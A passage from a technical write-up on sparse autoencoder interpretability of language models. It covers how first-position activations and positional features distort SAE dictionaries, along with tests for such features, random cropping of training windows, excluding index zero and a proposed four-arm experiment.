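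Small counts also produce false positives. A feature that fires ten times and is equally likely to fire at any position has a 0.26% chance of firing at index zero at least twice. In a dictionary of 24,576 such features, about 65 would do so.

A high share also doesn't distinguish the start of the window from text that tends to occur there. If every window opened a news article, a feature for "CNN" could have the same 900 firings. Mendoza-Smith's criterion for a positional feature, low entropy over positions and high entropy over tokens, partly solves this problem. The imaginary feature has a position entropy of 1.2 bits, compared with 7 bits for a feature that fires evenly across 128 indices. A "CNN" detector would also have low position entropy, but its token entropy would be close to zero. The criterion doesn't help when every window starts with BOS, because a position-zero feature then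 fires on a single token too.

A related measure comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, who looked for positional neurons in the MLPs of Meta's OPT models. They calculated the mutual information between a neuron's firing and its position. If $r_i$ is the fraction of tokens at index $i$ on which the neuron fires and $r$ is the fraction over all tokens, then

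$$I = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\left[r_i \log\frac{r_i}{r} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-r}\right]$$

They called a neuron positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05 on 2,048-token inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) followed the same procedure and found position neurons mostly in layers 0 to 2.

The cut-off is too high for position-zero features, because $I$ can't be larger than the entropy of the firing, which is tiny for anything that fires rarely. With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires at index zero in every 2,048-token input and nowhere else has an $I$ of only 0.004. It would have to fire at about 18 of the 2,048 positions to reach the cut-off of 0.05. Dividing $I$ by the entropy of the firing solves this. The imaginary feature has an $I$ of 0.037 out of a possible 0.046, so the index accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty over whether it fires.

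Voita and colleagues repeated the measurement on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. A firing pattern that stays the same across all three is unlikely to come from particular words. It could still come from document openings, if the windows in every collection start where documents do.

### How strongly it fires there

Counting firings can miss a first-position feature that also fires weakly elsewhere. The one that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 was active on about 30% of all tokens. Even if it fires in every window's first position, those firings make up only 5% of its total in 64-token windows, which is about three times the uniform share. Its activation was much higher at the first position, though, and the position score from the layer-0 study of GPT-2 makes use of that. At later layers it isn't possible to run every token at every index in every context, so the average has to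 come from a sample of $S$ windows:

$$s_j = \max_i \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} z_{s,i,j}$$

The imaginary feature has a mean activation of 27 at index zero and about 0.002 at the other indices, so its score is 27.

That number alone can't identify a position feature, because a feature with an activation of 27 on every token has the same score. Dividing the score by the feature's mean over all indices separates the two cases. The ratio is 1 for the constant feature and 127 for the imaginary one, out of a maximum of 128. But a feature that fires only once in the whole sample also has a ratio of 128, so the ratio is useful only for features that fire a reasonable number of times.

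Neither the firing share nor the position score detects a feature that follows the distance from the last full stop, because full stops occur at all indices. The rank correlations of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues are better at finding such features but very poor at finding position-zero features. A feature that fires at the first of 1,024 positions in every window and nowhere else has a rank correlation of only −0.05 with the index, so it falls well short of their cut-off of 0.4 in absolute value. A search for position features therefore needs both kinds of measure.

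### Alignment with PC1

The squared cosine that identifies tiles can also serve as a test for position. For a feature with decoder direction $d_j$, it is

$$a_j = \cos^2(d_j, v_1)$$

This needs only the decoder and an estimate of PC1, not a record of when the feature fires. Delisle and Tan computed PC1 from 50,000 activations. If the hypothetical feature has an alignment of 0.05, well above the cut-off of 0.01, it is probably a tile.

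This cut-off is less strict in narrow models, because a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average alignment of $1/d$. In a dictionary of Delisle and Tan's usual size, about 17 of 3,072 random directions in GPT-2 and 48 of 2,048 in Pythia-70M would exceed 0.01 by chance, but practically none would in Llama-3.1-8B. Trained directions aren't random, so these figures are only a guide. For some experiments, Delisle and Tan used a much looser cut-off of five times the median alignment, which about 13% of random directions would exceed.

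Alignment with PC1 indicates that a feature tracks position only if PC1 also tracks position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still explains 99.7% of the variance after the first position is left out, so an aligned feature there may well respond to later tokens. The test can also miss position features, because most information about later positions lies outside PC1. For example, a feature for indices 40 to 60 could have no alignment with PC1. In Gemma-2-2B without BOS, PC1 explains only 9% of the variance, so there is little reason to link alignment with massive activations. Before using this test, one should check how much variance PC1 explains and which tokens have large coefficients along it.

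### Moving the passage

A stronger test changes a token's index and records how the feature's activation changes. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) offers an early way to measure the result. It reports the percentage of a neuron's variance that disappears after conditioning on position in the sentence, and the same percentage for the identity of the current token. Many of the highest-ranked neurons followed position. In ordinary text, token and position can account for the same variance. For example, if "CNN" occurs only at the start of windows, conditioning on either the token or the index removes all the variance of a feature that fires there.

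A shift test removes the overlap by putting each token at every index. For 128-token windows, the test takes a 255-token passage and starts a window at each token. Each of the last 128 tokens then appears once at every index from 0 to 127. Later windows run out of text early, but this doesn't matter because no token attends to later ones.

Write $z_{u,i}$ for the feature's activation on token $u$ at index $i$. The bars below are averages over whichever subscript a dot replaces, and $\bar z$ is the average over everything. With $T$ tokens and $L$ indices, the variance divides into

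$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_u (\bar z_{u\cdot} - \bar z)^2}_{\text{token}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_i (\bar z_{\cdot i} - \bar z)^2}_{\text{index}} + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder comes from particular combinations of token and index. If the imaginary feature has an activation of 30 on nine tenths of the tokens when they are at index zero, and is otherwise inactive, the index accounts for 90% of its variance, the token for 0.1% and the remainder for 10%. A "CNN" detector would fire on the same token at any index, so the token would account for nearly all of its variance, even though a count of firings by index looks the same for both features.

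But starting the window later also removes context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that fires mainly on tokens after phrases such as "cup of". If each of those words is one token, the feature won't fire on "coffee" at index zero or one, because the phrase is missing or incomplete, but will fire at the other 126 indices. The feature would therefore look partly positional in the test, although it responds to a phrase. The error will be larger for features that depend on text from much earlier.

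A fixed prefix controls for the lost text. The prefix could be the 32 tokens before the target passage, with different amounts of filler text added in front to move the prefix and passage together. The passage then always follows the same 32 tokens, whatever its index. A feature that relies only on those tokens should stay the same, while one that follows the index should change. The filler is also context, so it is worth repeating the test with several unrelated fillers and averaging the results. Suppose the imaginary feature never fires on the target passage once there is a prefix. Then it doesn't follow the index in general, only some condition at the very start of the window.

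Adding a prefix can't separate the effect of index zero from that of missing context, because it changes both. In GPT-2, one can change the positional embeddings without changing the text, for example by running the same 128 tokens with the embeddings for indices 40 to 167. The first token then has the embedding for index 40 but still has no context. If the imaginary feature still fires on 850 of the 1,000 first tokens, most of its response comes from the missing context. A failure to fire would be harder to interpret, because GPT-2 may behave strangely on such input.

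If a model uses only rotary encoding, adding 40 to every position should change its activations only by rounding error, because attention depends on the distances between tokens, which stay the same. Any feature response at the start of the window must then come from the available context or from the token itself.

### With and without a BOS token

The next test is to run the model on the same text with and without a BOS token at the front, and compare the feature's activation on the BOS token with its activation on the first token of text in each run.

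| On BOS | On the first text token after BOS | On the first text token without BOS | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Does not fire | Fires | No earlier context |
| Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire | The BOS token itself |
| Does not fire | Fires | Fires | The start of the visible text |
| Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires | An ordinary token with no earlier context |

The imaginary feature fires on 90% of first tokens without BOS. Suppose it also fires on BOS in all 1,000 windows, but on only 10 of the text tokens immediately after BOS. This agrees with the first row. The 1,000 firings on BOS count as a single observation because the BOS vector is identical in every window.

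Removing BOS can change much more than the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, leaving out index zero reduces PC1's share of the variance to 2.9%, but without BOS the share is still 91.3%. Other tokens evidently have massive activations when BOS is missing, so a feature that starts firing on later tokens without BOS may be responding to this change. If the SAE's training windows always included BOS, the SAE is also working outside its training data. And in a model that has never run without BOS, the predictions may collapse, as they did in the small models of Barbero and colleagues.

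### Why ablation rankings mislead

Ranking GPT-2's features by the damage from removing them selects mostly tiles, and other standard measures do little better. When Delisle and Tan set each activation to zero, 5.5% of the top 50 features recur in another run. The share is 4% when they replace each activation with its average and 12.5% when they multiply activations by gradients.

Resample ablation is more revealing. Instead of setting a feature's activation to zero, it substitutes values that the feature had elsewhere. Delisle and Tan used 16 random draws per feature and compared three rules for choosing the replacement:

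- *Marginal* resampling replaces the activation at every token with a random draw from all the feature's activations, including zeros.
- *Support-preserving* resampling leaves zeros alone and replaces only positive activations, drawing from the feature's other positive values.
- *Position-stratified* resampling does the same but draws from similar positions. Indices zero and one each have their own group, followed by 2–3, 4–7 and so on, up to a group for 64 and above. If a group has fewer than 32 positive values, the draw comes from all positions.

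The imaginary feature is active on one token in 128. Marginal resampling almost always sets it to zero at index zero and turns it on about once per window at some other token, usually with an activation near 30. If the feature is a tile, the first change breaks a cancellation and the second adds a large vector where none belongs. Both can damage the predictions badly. Support-preserving resampling replaces an activation of about 30 with another of about 30 in nine draws out of ten, which changes almost nothing. The remaining draws give a value near 2. Position-stratified resampling prevents those too, because it replaces a value at index zero with another value from index zero.

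The results for real SAEs follow this pattern in most models. The table gives the percentage of top-50 features that recur.

| Model | Marginal | Support-preserving | Position-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 32.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.0 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
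| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

With the same GPT-2 dictionary, only 4% of the top 50 recur when activations are replaced at every token, compared with 83% when only the nonzero activations are replaced. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from switching features on or off, not from changing how strongly they fire. Taking position into account makes a clear further difference in the Pythia models but none in Qwen. That would make sense if Qwen's massive activations occur at many positions, because grouping by position would then do little to match them.

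Support-preserving resampling measures how much it matters which positive value a feature takes when it fires. A feature that always fires with the same activation therefore scores zero, even if the model would fail without it, so the method isn't simply a better measure of importance. Its ranking is often closer to what a researcher looking for content features wants, but it doesn't show whether the first-position signal is useful.

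Delisle and Tan also tested the original ranking on a grammar task. From the top 50, they picked five features and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". A successful edit also had to leave the verb unchanged when only another noun differed. Excluding features with an alignment of at least 0.01 before choosing the top 50 raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and from 0% to 9% in GPT-2. The dictionary already contained features that encode grammatical number, but the tiles had ranked above them.

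### What automatic explanations can miss

To describe thousands of features, researchers usually give a language model examples of text in which each feature fires and ask it to write a description, rather than inspecting them by hand. The instructions usually direct the model's attention to the words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a prompt with the active tokens marked and instructions to find the text features that the examples have in common. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that reconstructs several sets of activations at once. It gives GPT-4o ten highly active tokens and fifteen inactive ones, each with five tokens of context on either side, with instructions to focus on the marked words.

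Neither prompt asks about the token's position in the window. A description such as "capitalized words at the start of a sentence" could fit the words but leave out that the feature fires only at index zero, as the label "sentence-initial" does in Mendoza-Smith's example. The absence of text before the token is a clue, but an explainer can't easily tell whether the original window started there or only the excerpt did. Descriptions can also leave out other kinds of dependence on context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found that a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired mostly after "cup of".

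It is unclear how often explainers mistake position for content, but Delisle and Tan's scores provide indirect evidence. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which excerpts would activate the feature. Each excerpt contained the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a random active excerpt above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

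| Model | Explainer | 100 most important features | 100 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Qwen | 0.551 | 0.773 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Mistral | 0.669 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 0.835 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral | 0.831 | 0.783 |

For the most important GPT-2 features, Qwen's descriptions were no better than guessing. This would be expected if they described the words in the examples while the features responded to position. But tiles are also hard to describe for other reasons, and the scores don't show what was wrong with each description. Mistral's descriptions did considerably better on GPT-2, but the model making the predictions also changed, to Qwen, so either change could be responsible.

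In Llama, by contrast, the PC1 features fire almost exclusively on the BOS token. Their explanation scores are high, probably because the same special token appears in every example, which makes the features easy to explain. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Llama activations without PC1, the score for the most important features fell from 0.835 to 0.742 with Qwen as the explainer. A high explanation score is therefore not evidence that a feature is about content.

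A simple improvement would be to give the explainer each token's window index and draw some inactive examples from the same indices as the active ones. A description such as "capitalized words at the start of a sentence" would then have to distinguish the 900 first-position tokens that activate the hypothetical feature from the 100 that don't, and it would probably fail.

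## Random cropping: the procedure, what it changes and what it leaves

Random cropping changes only where the training windows start; the language model, the SAE and its loss stay the same. In Stanford NLP's grouping code, for example, the first window starts at token zero of the packed stream, and replacing that zero with a random number is enough to implement random cropping.

### The procedure and its variants

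The simplest version shifts every cut in a packed stream by the same random amount and draws a new amount for each pass over the data. In the pseudocode below, L is the window length and m, normally zero, is the number of early vectors to discard from each window.

```
for each pass over the data:
    r = random integer from 0 to L - 1
    for start = r, r + L, r + 2L, ... while start + L <= length(stream):
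        window = stream[start : start + L]
        H = language model activations on window       # L vectors
        add H[m], ..., H[L - 1] to the shuffle buffer  # m = 0 keeps all
        when the buffer is full, train the SAE on shuffled batches
```

If the pipeline puts a BOS token at the front of each window, the window takes only L − 1 tokens from the stream, so consecutive windows start L − 1 tokens apart.

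One can also draw an independent starting point in each document, so that a window never contains text from two documents:

```
for each training window:
    d = random document with at least L tokens
    s = random integer from 0 to length(d) - L
    window = d[s : s + L]
```

Researchers have long trained language models themselves on random windows. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) describes a model trained on random sequences of 512 bytes, which could start or end in the middle of a sentence.

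The window length can vary too. Suppose each window is equally likely to have 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The average length is 240, so one vector in 240 comes from index zero. Since attention runs only backwards, the token at index 10 has the same vector whether its window ends after 64 tokens or after 512. Varying the length changes only how often each index occurs. If $\ell$ is the length, the share of vectors from index $i$ is

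$$\frac{P(\ell > i)}{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}$$

which is 0.42% for index 10 and 0.10% for index 300. For GPT-2, this would give the SAE some training on later positional embeddings, which the SAE that Chughtai and Lau studied had never received. If the windows follow one another in a packed stream, random lengths also make the starts random.

Setting m above zero gives each window a *run-in*, a stretch of text that the language model processes but the SAE doesn't train on. With L = 128 and m = 32, each window supplies 96 vectors, all with at least 32 earlier tokens of context. Consecutive windows must then overlap by 32 tokens to avoid losing text, so the language model processes a third more tokens. When training language models, Stanford NLP's code can similarly mask the tokens that overlapping windows share.

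The best length for a run-in probably depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. In the *Gemma Scope* error curves, the early rise ends after about ten tokens for MLP outputs and about 100 for attention outputs. A 100-token run-in would take up 78% of a 128-token window but only 10% of a 1,024-token window. For prediction, a moderate run-in can be enough. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* reports 0.87413 bits per byte when its model scored the second half of each window at once, so that every byte had at least 256 bytes before it. Processing a full window for each byte lowered this only to 0.874055. SAE features could be more sensitive to missing context than that model's average loss was.

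A run-in also removes index zero from the training data, so a benefit from it could come from either the cropping or the exclusion.

### Following one token

Fixed cuts from the start of a 1,000-token document give seven full 128-token windows, which begin at tokens 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 640 and 768, with 104 tokens left over. Token 384 is at index zero on every pass, so it never has any earlier text as context. Token 511 is always at index 127, with as much context as the window allows.

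With a random shift $r$, token $t$ has the index

$$i = (t - r) \bmod 128$$

All 128 values of $r$ are equally likely, so all indices are too. Token 384 is at index zero only when $r = 0$, or once in 128 passes on average. The average number of earlier tokens available to it is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + 127}{128} = 63.5$$

The same holds for any token in the interior of the document. In a packed stream, tokens near the start of the document have the same average, but some of their context comes from the previous document.

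The average context over all tokens is also 63.5 tokens under fixed cuts. Random shifting doesn't increase that average, but it keeps the same tokens from being short of context every time.

Random cropping also makes a token's index independent of the token and its surrounding text. Every token in the stream has the same chance, 1/L, of landing at each index. If a feature still fires more often at some indices than at others, the cause must be the model's response to the index or to missing context, not a tendency for certain words to occur there. This makes the firing counts from the previous section much easier to interpret, and a researcher can get that benefit by cropping only the evaluation data, without retraining the SAE.

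A random shift provides only limited data augmentation. An SAE trained for five passes receives five versions of each token's vector, but there is a 96% chance that token 384 is not at index zero in any of them. The SAE learns about first positions from whichever tokens happen to land there.

### What cropping leaves in place

Every crop has a first token, so random cropping leaves the share of vectors from index zero at $1/L$, or 0.78% at a length of 128.

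The first token of a crop can attend only to itself, so it still becomes the attention sink. Cropping changes which tokens come first. If the old windows all started at the beginning of documents, the new ones also start with commas, verbs and word fragments. This should make little difference to the size of the first-position vector, because almost any vocabulary item produces a massive activation there in the models that Sun and colleagues tested. PC1's share of the variance should therefore also stay about the same, since the earlier approximation depends on the window length but not on the starting point. An SAE trained on random crops receives as many first-position vectors as before, about as far from the others, and using features to represent them improves reconstruction as much as before.

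If every window starts with a BOS token, as in TransformerLens by default, cropping doesn't change the vector at index zero and can affect only the vectors after it.

Cropping also leaves the range of position indices unchanged, so it doesn't help a GPT-2 SAE past the end of its training window. A related technique for language models does extend the range. *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (2023) reviews evidence that absolute position embeddings overfit to certain positions, and describes a remedy from Kiyono and others (2021), which pads the input or offsets its position indices at random during fine-tuning. It also describes a method that samples the indices from a range much longer than the input, which improved performance on longer texts.

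Random offsets would expose a GPT-2 SAE to the missing position embeddings, but GPT-2 never trained on inputs whose first token had a position number such as 500. A safer way is to run GPT-2 on full 1,024-token windows and train the SAE on a random sample of the vectors from each. This takes more computation per training vector. It also means that only about 0.1% of the training vectors come from index zero, though this reduction is due to the longer windows and not to randomizing their starts.

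### How the gain depends on the baseline

The effect of cropping depends on how the pipeline previously cut the text. The table shows the share of index-zero tokens that start a document, for 1,000-token documents and 128-token windows.

| Way of cutting | Fixed cuts | Random cropping |
|---|---|---|
| First 128 tokens of each document | 100% | 0.11% |
| Each document separately, full windows only | 14% | 0.11% |
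| Packed stream with one separator between documents | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Any of these, with BOS at the front of each window | None | None |

Random cropping could help most in pipelines that keep only the start of each document, as Mendoza-Smith and Ge et al. do. Ge et al. use 256-token windows, so a 900-token article contains 645 possible crops, but their code uses only the first. Random starts would separate document openings from index zero, but they would also give the SAE the middles and ends of articles for the first time. An improvement over this baseline could therefore come from the new text alone.

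A packed stream cut at fixed intervals already has varied content at index zero. In the example, each document and its separator take 1,001 tokens. Because 1,001 and 128 have no common factor, the cuts fall on each of the 1,001 positions equally often in the long run. Shifting the cuts does not change this distribution, so an SAE trained on a single pass gains nothing on average from a random shift. Over repeated passes, random shifts provide new vectors instead of repeating the old ones. The benefit is probably small, since an SAE usually trains on far more vectors than it could memorize.

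An exception occurs when document lengths happen to fit the windows. If every document and its separator took up exactly 1,024 tokens, the cuts would fall at the same eight places in each one. This is unlikely in web text, but it can happen when an earlier processing step has trimmed documents to a standard size.

Storing activations limits cropping further. SAELens can compute activations once and reuse them in later training runs, but this also keeps the window boundaries the same. Mendoza-Smith's SAE goes through its 210,000 vectors about six times, so shifting the windows each time would require running Pythia-70M about six times instead of once. Tokenizing text in advance limits cropping less if the rows are long. The SAELens manual lists tokenized datasets with rows of up to 8,192 tokens, and a row of that length contains 8,065 different 128-token crops. The manual describes a setting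 for the window length but none for a random start.

### Independent starts and document openings

Drawing an independent start in each document samples tokens near the beginning and end of the document less often than those in the middle, which shifting a packed stream doesn't do. A 1,000-token document has 873 possible 128-token crops. Only one includes token 0, while 128 include token 500.

| Token | Chance of being in the crop | Possible indices | Average number of earlier tokens |
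|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/873 (0.1%) | 0 only | 0 |
| 10 | 11/873 (1.3%) | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| 63 | 64/873 (7.3%) | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
| 500 | 128/873 (14.7%) | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 999 | 1/873 (0.1%) | 127 only | 127 |

The first 32 tokens make up 3.2% of the document but only 0.47% of the training data, so the autoencoder would have few examples from which to learn features for headlines, bylines or opening phrases. With independent starts, few tokens at index zero open a document, but token 0 is still always at index zero when it appears, and the massive activation there makes its content hard to recover.

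Several remedies are possible:

- Shift a packed stream instead. Every token then appears about once per pass, and document openings can land at any index, although they follow unrelated text.
- Let the window start before the document does, and keep whatever part of it overlaps. There are then 1,127 possible starts, from −127 to 999, and every token is in exactly 128 of the resulting windows. But 128 of those windows open with token 0, so 11% of them have a document opening at index zero.
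- Start some windows at token 0 on purpose. If a fraction $p$ of the windows does this, token 0 appears as often as token 500 when $p = (L-1)/n$, which is 12.7% for a document of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens. Tokens late in the first window then appear up to twice as often as the rest, and the end of the document remains rare.

Weighting each token's loss by the inverse of its chance of appearing would make the first-position problem worse. Token 0 would get 128 times the weight of token 500, and since token 0 is always at index zero, the loss would reward first-position features even more.

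Independent starts also favour short documents. Every crop of a 200-token document contains token 100, while one in seven crops of a 1,000-token document contains token 500. Choosing each document with probability proportional to its number of possible starts corrects this, because every valid window in the collection is then equally likely to be chosen.

### The nearest evidence

No published experiment appears to have compared random cropping with fixed cuts in SAEs for language models. The closest evidence comes from *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026), which compares cutting text into blocks with keeping dialogues separate when training SAEs on chat models. Its method, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), formats each dialogue with the model's chat template and runs it through the model on its own, truncating it only after 8,192 tokens. Both baselines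 use blocks of 2,048 tokens, one cut from the Pile and the other from the same dialogues as FAST, joined end to end. Each SAE trained on about 41 million tokens.

The best-known figures are reconstruction errors of 0.6468 for FAST, 5.1985 for the Pile blocks and 1.5093 for the joined dialogues. These are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error, so the error with the Pile is 23 times as large as with FAST. They cover only the tokens of the chat template, such as the markers that open and close a turn and the role names "user" and "assistant". Li and colleagues quote the first two figures in their ICML abstract without mentioning that restriction. All three come from ReLU SAEs for a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

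| Training text | Template tokens, log error | Template tokens, error | All tokens, log error | All tokens, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile in blocks | 5.1985 | 36.7 | 2.0024 | 4.01 |
| Dialogues in blocks | 1.5093 | 2.85 | 1.4749 | 2.78 |
| Whole dialogues (FAST) | 0.6468 | 1.57 | 1.3892 | 2.62 |

Over all tokens, the error with FAST is 35% lower than with the Pile but only 6% lower than with blocks of the same dialogues joined together. The comparison with the Pile is weak evidence about the effect of cutting, because the training text also differs. The comparison with the joined dialogues may be confounded too, because Li and colleagues describe adding the chat template as part of FAST, and it is unclear whether the joined dialogues had it.

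FAST does not always have the lowest error. In layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the joined dialogues gave a lower error over all tokens in both ReLU SAEs. In layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST had 25 times the error of its Pile-trained counterpart.

Li and colleagues held the sparsity coefficient fixed rather than the number of active features, so a lower error may partly reflect a less sparse SAE. This is a particular concern for their JumpReLU SAEs. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the JumpReLU SAE trained with FAST has an error about 17,000 times lower than the ReLU SAE's, which suggests it is hardly sparse.

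They did check whether FAST benefits from its longer limit. With that JumpReLU SAE, the log error over all tokens was −15.56 for whole dialogues of up to 8,192 tokens, −15.42 for dialogues truncated at 2,048, and −14.80 for the joined blocks. The longer limit therefore explains little of the difference between FAST and the joined blocks, as expected, since 96.6% of the dialogues have at most 2,048 tokens.

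Their own explanation is attention contamination. In a block of joined dialogues, tokens can attend to an unrelated dialogue, which Li and colleagues expect to add noise to the SAE's training gradient $g$. They measure this with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{GSNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

If the unrelated text adds noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient, it increases the gradient's variance without changing its mean, so the ratio must fall. Li and colleagues tested this by putting 512 random tokens from another corpus in front of each dialogue. At the start of training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.28, and it stayed lower over the first 100 steps. However, the full training runs have 320,000 steps, and they report no final reconstruction error for dialogues with the random prefix.

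The prefix also moves the dialogue away from the first position, which allows another explanation. Suppose that a few very long vectors dominate the gradient, that a fraction $p$ of training batches contains one, and that each contributes the same gradient $G$. The mean is then $pG$ and the variance is $p(1-p)\|G\|^2$, so

$$\mathrm{GSNR} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which rises with $p$. The batches have 128 tokens, so with 2,048-token blocks about 6% of them contain a first-position vector. Whole dialogues are usually shorter and would supply more. If the SAE also trains on the prefix, adding 512 tokens to each dialogue makes these vectors rarer again. The ratio would then follow the same pattern without any contamination. This is a conjecture, but the published comparison doesn't exclude it.

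Position may also affect the errors on template tokens. Qwen's chat template opens with a turn marker, so the marker that begins a dialogue is always at index zero in FAST but rarely in joined blocks. For ReLU SAEs in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the error on template tokens is 455 times as high with the Pile as with FAST. It is only 1.4 times as high in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the dialogue opens with a BOS token that the template error leaves out. Still, the first position can't be the only cause. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the FAST feature that fires most strongly on the turn marker averages 39.9 on that marker and 37.2 on the word "user", which is never first.

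FAST chooses windows in the opposite way to random cropping. It starts every window where a dialogue starts, which probably increases the share of first-position vectors. Its results therefore can't support cropping, and for chat models they are a reason for caution, because a crop from the middle of a dialogue lacks the instructions and earlier turns that the model would normally have. Running the whole dialogue and training the SAE on a random part of its vectors would avoid this. For base models, Li and colleagues suggest that unrelated context may even act as a useful regularizer, though they didn't test this.

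### A four-arm experiment

A direct test needs to vary cropping and the use of index zero separately, which gives four arms:

- fixed cuts, with all positions
- random cropping, with all positions
- fixed cuts, without index zero
- random cropping, without index zero

All four arms should train on the same text. One way to do this is to trim each document to 1,023 tokens and add a separator, using the exception described above. With fixed cuts every 128 tokens in the packed stream, every document then starts at a cut, and one window in eight opens a document. Random cropping shifts the cuts in the same stream, so that on average only one window in 1,024 opens a document. The code should draw a new shift about every 100 documents, because a single shift for the whole pass would still put the cuts at the same eight places in every document.

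GPT-2 is a good first model because it normally runs without a BOS token and nearly all of its PC1 variance comes from the first position. With 20,000 documents and five passes, each SAE would train on about 102 million vectors. The arms without index zero would need 0.8% more windows to match that. Using Delisle and Tan's TopK settings (3,072 features, 64 active) would allow a comparison with their median of 65 tiles.

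Each arm also needs several random seeds. With these settings, only 47% of GPT-2's features recur when nothing but the seed changes, so a 45% match between two arms would be almost no evidence that the arms differ. *dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares features across SAEs by their decoder weights and examines how much the dataset matters relative to the seed. In the same comparison here, a lower match between arms than between seeds within an arm would show that the way of cutting has changed the dictionary. Starting the four arms from the same set of initial weights would reduce the noise.

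The evaluation should use the same held-out documents for every arm, cropped at all 128 shifts, and report results separately for each index. It should compute PC1 from one set of activations shared by all arms. If each arm used its own activations, leaving out index zero would change both the SAE and the direction that defines content FVU. The evaluation should also report prediction loss separately for the first position and the rest, since Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction can do more damage at the first position.

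The mechanism described so far leads to the following predictions for GPT-2.

| Kind of feature | Fixed cuts | Random cropping | Fixed cuts, no index zero | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-zero features and PC1 tiles | About 65 | About 65 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Features for the opening words of a document | Fire at low indices | Fire at any index | Fire at low indices, with no examples of the first word | Fire at any index |
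| Features for ranges of later indices | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Features for sentence starts | Fire at most indices | Fire at most indices | Fire at most indices | Fire at most indices |
| Topic and grammar features | Baseline | About the same | Slightly better | Slightly better |

The clearest prediction is that random cropping alone will hardly change the number of tiles. If it halved that number, the explanation would be wrong or seriously incomplete, because the choice of first token would then matter much more than the lack of context. Leaving out index zero should free about 65 features, or 2% of the dictionary, for other uses, but will probably improve content FVU only slightly, if at all.

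The two changes should interact for document openings. With fixed cuts, leaving out index zero also removes the first word of every document from the training data. With random cropping, that word is usually at some later index and stays in. To measure such an interaction for any outcome $y$, such as the error on the first word of each document, one can compare the effect of cropping with and without index zero:

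$$(y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{no zero}}) - (y_{\text{crop}} - y_{\text{fixed}})$$

The error should be measured on the first word where it appears away from index zero, since two of the arms never train there.

Repeating the experiment in other settings would test the explanation further. If the documents keep their natural lengths, fixed and random cuts of the packed stream should give almost the same dictionaries. In Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token, cropping cannot change anything at index zero, so the first two arms should have equally many BOS features. In Pythia-160M, many tiles should remain even without index zero, because later tokens in the window also have massive activations.

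## Excluding, filtering or separating the first position

With random cropping, the SAE still trains on one first-position vector from every window. Researchers can instead exclude that vector from training, shrink it, or reconstruct its largest component separately. Delisle and Tan compared most of these options on the same models, so the evidence on them is much better than the evidence on cropping.

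### Leaving out the first token

Large public collections of SAEs mostly exclude special tokens from their training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* excluded activations at BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It also included some SAEs trained on a chat version of Gemma 2, where every input opens with the same markers for the user's turn. Activations at those markers were excluded too, because their vectors are much longer than the rest and identical in every document. *Llama Scope* put a BOS token before each document of up to 1,024 tokens, then dropped the activations at BOS and end-of-text tokens. In both cases the language model still processes the BOS token, so later tokens can use it as an attention sink.

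GPT-2 and Pythia normally run without BOS, so a filter for special tokens would keep their first-position vectors. A researcher has to drop those vectors by index instead, for example by setting m = 1 in the cropping procedure, and has to do so before shuffling, which discards the index. With 128-token windows, dropping them removes 0.8% of the training data.

How much this helps depends on the model. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1 after each exclusion, using passages of up to 128 tokens. The next table shows the percentage of variance PC1 explains.

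| Model | BOS added | All tokens | Without the first place | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
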